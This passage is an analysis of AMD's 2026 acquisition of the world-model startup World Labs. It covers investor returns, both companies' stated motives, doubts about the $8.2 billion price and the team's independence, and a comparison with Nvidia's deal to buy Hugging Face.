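A higher price in February was bad for the new investors but good for the 2024 investors, who kept more of the company because World Labs sold a smaller stake to raise the same $1 billion. On the first two valuations, the 2024 investors' $230 million grew to between $1.5 billion and $1.6 billion. World Labs reportedly raised that $230 million in more than one round, so the earliest investors probably paid less per share and did better than the table shows.

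These figures assume that World Labs issued no other shares between February and the sale. It may have issued some to help pay for SceniX, which it bought in July. If that increased its share count by 3%, the multiples of 1.64 and 1.37 would fall to 1.59 and 1.33. The table also assumes ordinary terms, under which liquidation preferences made no difference at this price.

The February investors gained 37% to 64% in nine months, a high return but less impressive next to the rest of the chip industry in 2026. AMD's shares nearly tripled in price between the start of the year and late September. AMD shareholders also took less risk than the investors backing a startup, and they could have sold on any trading day.

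They also received AMD shares, so their gains could still change with AMD's share price. If the February valuation was $6 billion, a 27% fall from the share price used in the deal would wipe out their profit. If the valuation was $5 billion, the price would have to fall 39%.

Investors from 2024 had more reason to welcome the offer than those from February. Many startups have a drag-along clause, which lets an agreed majority of shareholders force the rest to join a sale. The terms at World Labs are not public, so it is unclear whether the February investors could have blocked the deal. They may not have wanted to, since many startups are still private years after a late funding round.

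Nvidia invested in World Labs in both 2024 and 2026. If AMD paid all the shareholders in the same way, Nvidia received shares in its main rival and made a good profit on its 2024 investment.

Autodesk's accounts could eventually reveal the February price. The closing falls in the last quarter of its financial year, which runs from November to 31 January. If Autodesk states what its AMD shares were worth when it received them, dividing that value by the $200 million it invested would give its multiple. A value of $290 million, for example, would be a multiple of 1.45 and imply a February valuation of about $5.7 billion. But Autodesk may report the gain together with gains on its other investments, which would make the calculation impossible.

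### Why AMD wanted a model company

AMD's main stated reason for buying World Labs was to learn what future AI models will need from its chips. Gibson (2026) reports in *AMD to acquire World Labs to advance AI compute* that AMD expected World Labs' team to help it design hardware, software and systems around emerging models. Dina adds that AMD saw AI moving into robotics, simulation and other work with new computing needs.

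Knowing in advance which kind of AI work will grow could help AMD's designers decide whether to use a chip's limited space for more memory, faster connections or more arithmetic. A chip that suits a chatbot may be a poor choice for a world model. A world model running at 30 frames a second has to produce a new picture every 33 milliseconds, using earlier pictures to keep the scene consistent. A chatbot can take longer, so its operator can save money by processing many users' requests together.

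AMD could already learn a good deal without owning World Labs, because it had invested in the company twice, had worked with it since 2025, and had much larger customers, such as OpenAI, who could describe their needs. Buying World Labs gives AMD's engineers access to models still in development and lets AMD assign researchers to test chip designs before the chips are made. It also prevents other buyers, including Nvidia, from acquiring the team, though neither AMD nor World Labs has given that as a reason.

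Su cited talent first when Bloomberg Television asked about the purchase. She said AMD wanted access to the people Li had brought together, and to combine them with its own skills in hardware, software and systems. The team is small, at about 70 people, but hiring them one at a time would have been slow and might not have brought all three remaining founders.

Another attraction for AMD is having models to offer its own customers. Su expected the market to use both proprietary models and open ones, which anyone can download and run, and said that AMD would contribute more open models. World Labs also promised "widely accessible open models" in its announcement. That would be a big change for a company that has charged for Marble and Atlas, and the announcement does not specify whether either will become open. AMD can afford to give models away if they run well on its chips, because it can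 earn the money back on chip sales, as Nvidia can with Cosmos.

AMD's wider plan also follows Nvidia's example. According to The Straits Times, Nvidia pioneered selling AI chips with other equipment and services so that customers could start quickly, and it now uses this approach to reach customers beyond the large cloud companies. A factory owner who wants to test robots, for instance, may have no staff who can build a world model. AMD remains a distant second in AI chips and has been adding products so that it can supply more of a data centre. In *AMD agrees to buy World Labs to fill out its AI stack*, Singal (2026) expects the purchase to narrow Nvidia's lead "a little". That seems fair, since 70 researchers cannot quickly replace the software that developers have spent years writing for Nvidia's chips.

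### Why World Labs sold

Li gave computing power as the reason for the sale, telling Bloomberg Television that the company's need for it had grown with its ambition. World Labs probably had enough money for salaries, since it had raised $1 billion seven months before the sale and would spend about $70 million a year on staff even if each employee cost $1 million.

By common industry estimates, an AI data centre costs $40 billion to $50 billion for each gigawatt of power it uses, so $1 billion would pay for 20 to 25 megawatts. Anthropic's agreement with AMD covers up to two gigawatts, roughly 80 to 100 times as much. World Labs could have rented chips instead of buying them, and a world model may need less computing than Anthropic's models. But if World Labs expected to compete with Google on model size, it would have needed to raise far more than it did in February.

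Li also argued that hardware and models improve faster when the same company develops both. In a post that Oreskovic quotes, she wrote that without a dedicated hardware effort AI lacks efficiency and scale and, for World Labs' purposes, "remains trapped in the digital world". World Labs also wrote of "getting closer to the hardware" in its announcement. Her argument is plausible for robots, which often have to run their models on a small chip with limited power, since a robot that waits for a distant data centre may react too late to catch a falling glass.

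World Labs could have stayed AMD's partner and kept the freedom to use whichever chips were best, but Li has a much better chance of influencing AMD's chip designs as its chief scientist. A chipmaker spends years and a great deal of money on each design, and has little reason to change one for a customer with 70 employees.

AMD's ownership may also make computing cheaper for World Labs, because AMD can supply the chips at what they cost to make. The real saving is smaller when chips are scarce, since each chip World Labs uses could be one that AMD would otherwise have sold.

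The price was very likely also a motive, though none of the published statements mentions it. The founders exchanged their shares in a young company, whose revenue was unknown and whose rivals included Google and Nvidia, for shares in AMD, one of the world's most valuable companies.

### Doubts about the price, the fit and the team's independence

World Labs' own business is unlikely to justify the $8.2 billion price soon. At 20 times revenue, the multiple used earlier for the January figure, the company would need sales of $410 million a year, equivalent to nearly a million Pro subscriptions to Marble.

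AMD could afford World Labs, but that doesn't show the company was worth the price. AMD could argue that it was buying the researchers rather than the subscriptions. Its shareholders gave up 0.8% of AMD, so they break even if the researchers make the rest of AMD about 0.8% more valuable, and one better decision about a future chip might achieve that. But nobody could measure such a small effect, and the same argument would justify a price of $16 billion almost as easily, since AMD would then need an improvement of only 1.6%.

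AMD's share price is little help in judging whether World Labs was worth $8.2 billion. Oreskovic reports that the shares were roughly flat in after-hours trading on the day of the announcement. If investors had thought World Labs worthless, the shares should have fallen by about 0.8%, but they often move by more than that in a day for no clear reason.

The purchase may also strain AMD's relations with customers that compete with World Labs. Luma AI, which makes video models, runs much of its work on AMD's chips, and AMD has invested in Runway, a direct rival of World Labs. These companies may now hesitate to show AMD their plans. Nvidia has the same conflict, because it develops Cosmos and sells chips to other makers of world models, and its sales have not visibly suffered. But many of Nvidia's customers feel they have no good alternative, whereas AMD's can usually switch to Nvidia. AMD therefore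 has more need to reassure its customers, for instance by keeping their confidential plans from World Labs' staff.

World Labs' products suit some of AMD's markets, even though its customers include film-makers and architects, who are not AMD's usual buyers of AI chips. EconoTimes lists gaming and embedded systems, the computers built into other machines, among those markets. Marble can generate scenery for games, and SceniX's methods train robots that need embedded chips. World Labs was still launching products while the sale went through, releasing Atlas to the public four days before AMD announced the completion. The longer-term outlook for Marble's subscribers is less clear, because Evertiq's and EconoTimes' accounts of the completion describe plans for research and hardware but do not mention subscriptions.

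World Labs' team now has two jobs, improving its own models and helping AMD's engineers. When both need the same people or chips, AMD decides which comes first. Researchers may also have to use AMD's chips for work that would run better on Nvidia's, which they were free to use when they built RTFM.

Li's position gives the team some protection because she can take disagreements directly to Su. AMD also has a reason to protect the team, since it bought World Labs to learn early how models will develop. It would lose that knowledge if the researchers stopped building advanced models and became a support department. However, neither company has announced a guaranteed research budget or a period in which AMD will leave the team alone. If AMD's profits fell, long-term research on world models would be easy to cut.

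### Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face

Shortly before the World Labs deal, another chipmaker, Nvidia, agreed to buy Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. The Straits Times puts the price at about $13 billion.

| | AMD and World Labs | Nvidia and Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Price | About $8.2 billion | About $13 billion |
| Buyer's approximate value | $1 trillion | More than $5 trillion |
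| Price as a share of the buyer's value | 0.8% | Less than 0.3% |
| Last known or reported valuation | About $5 billion in January 2026 | $4.5 billion in 2023 |
| Main thing bought | A research team and its models | A meeting place for developers |

World Labs cost less in dollars than Hugging Face, but AMD gave up about three times as large a share of its own value. It also bought a less established business. Developers have used Hugging Face's site for years, and they have reasons to stay because so many models and tools are already there. World Labs' value depends more on the future work of its researchers, who can leave.

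The Hugging Face price makes $8.2 billion look less unusual, since two chipmakers were willing to pay billions for companies that could help them sell chips. But it is weak evidence that either price was right. The rivals were watching each other in a rising market, and Nvidia's recent purchase may have added to the pressure on AMD to buy.

Hugging Face's independence is a greater concern than World Labs'. Its site is useful because it hosts models from everyone and works with chips from many manufacturers. AMD and Nvidia both invested in the company in 2023. If Nvidia favored models that run best on its own chips, developers using AMD's would be at a disadvantage. World Labs has never had a comparable role, so a change in its policy would affect far fewer people.

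The Nvidia deal could still affect AMD's plans for World Labs. Developers commonly download open models from Hugging Face, so if AMD releases open world models, it may have to rely on a site owned by Nvidia to reach those developers.
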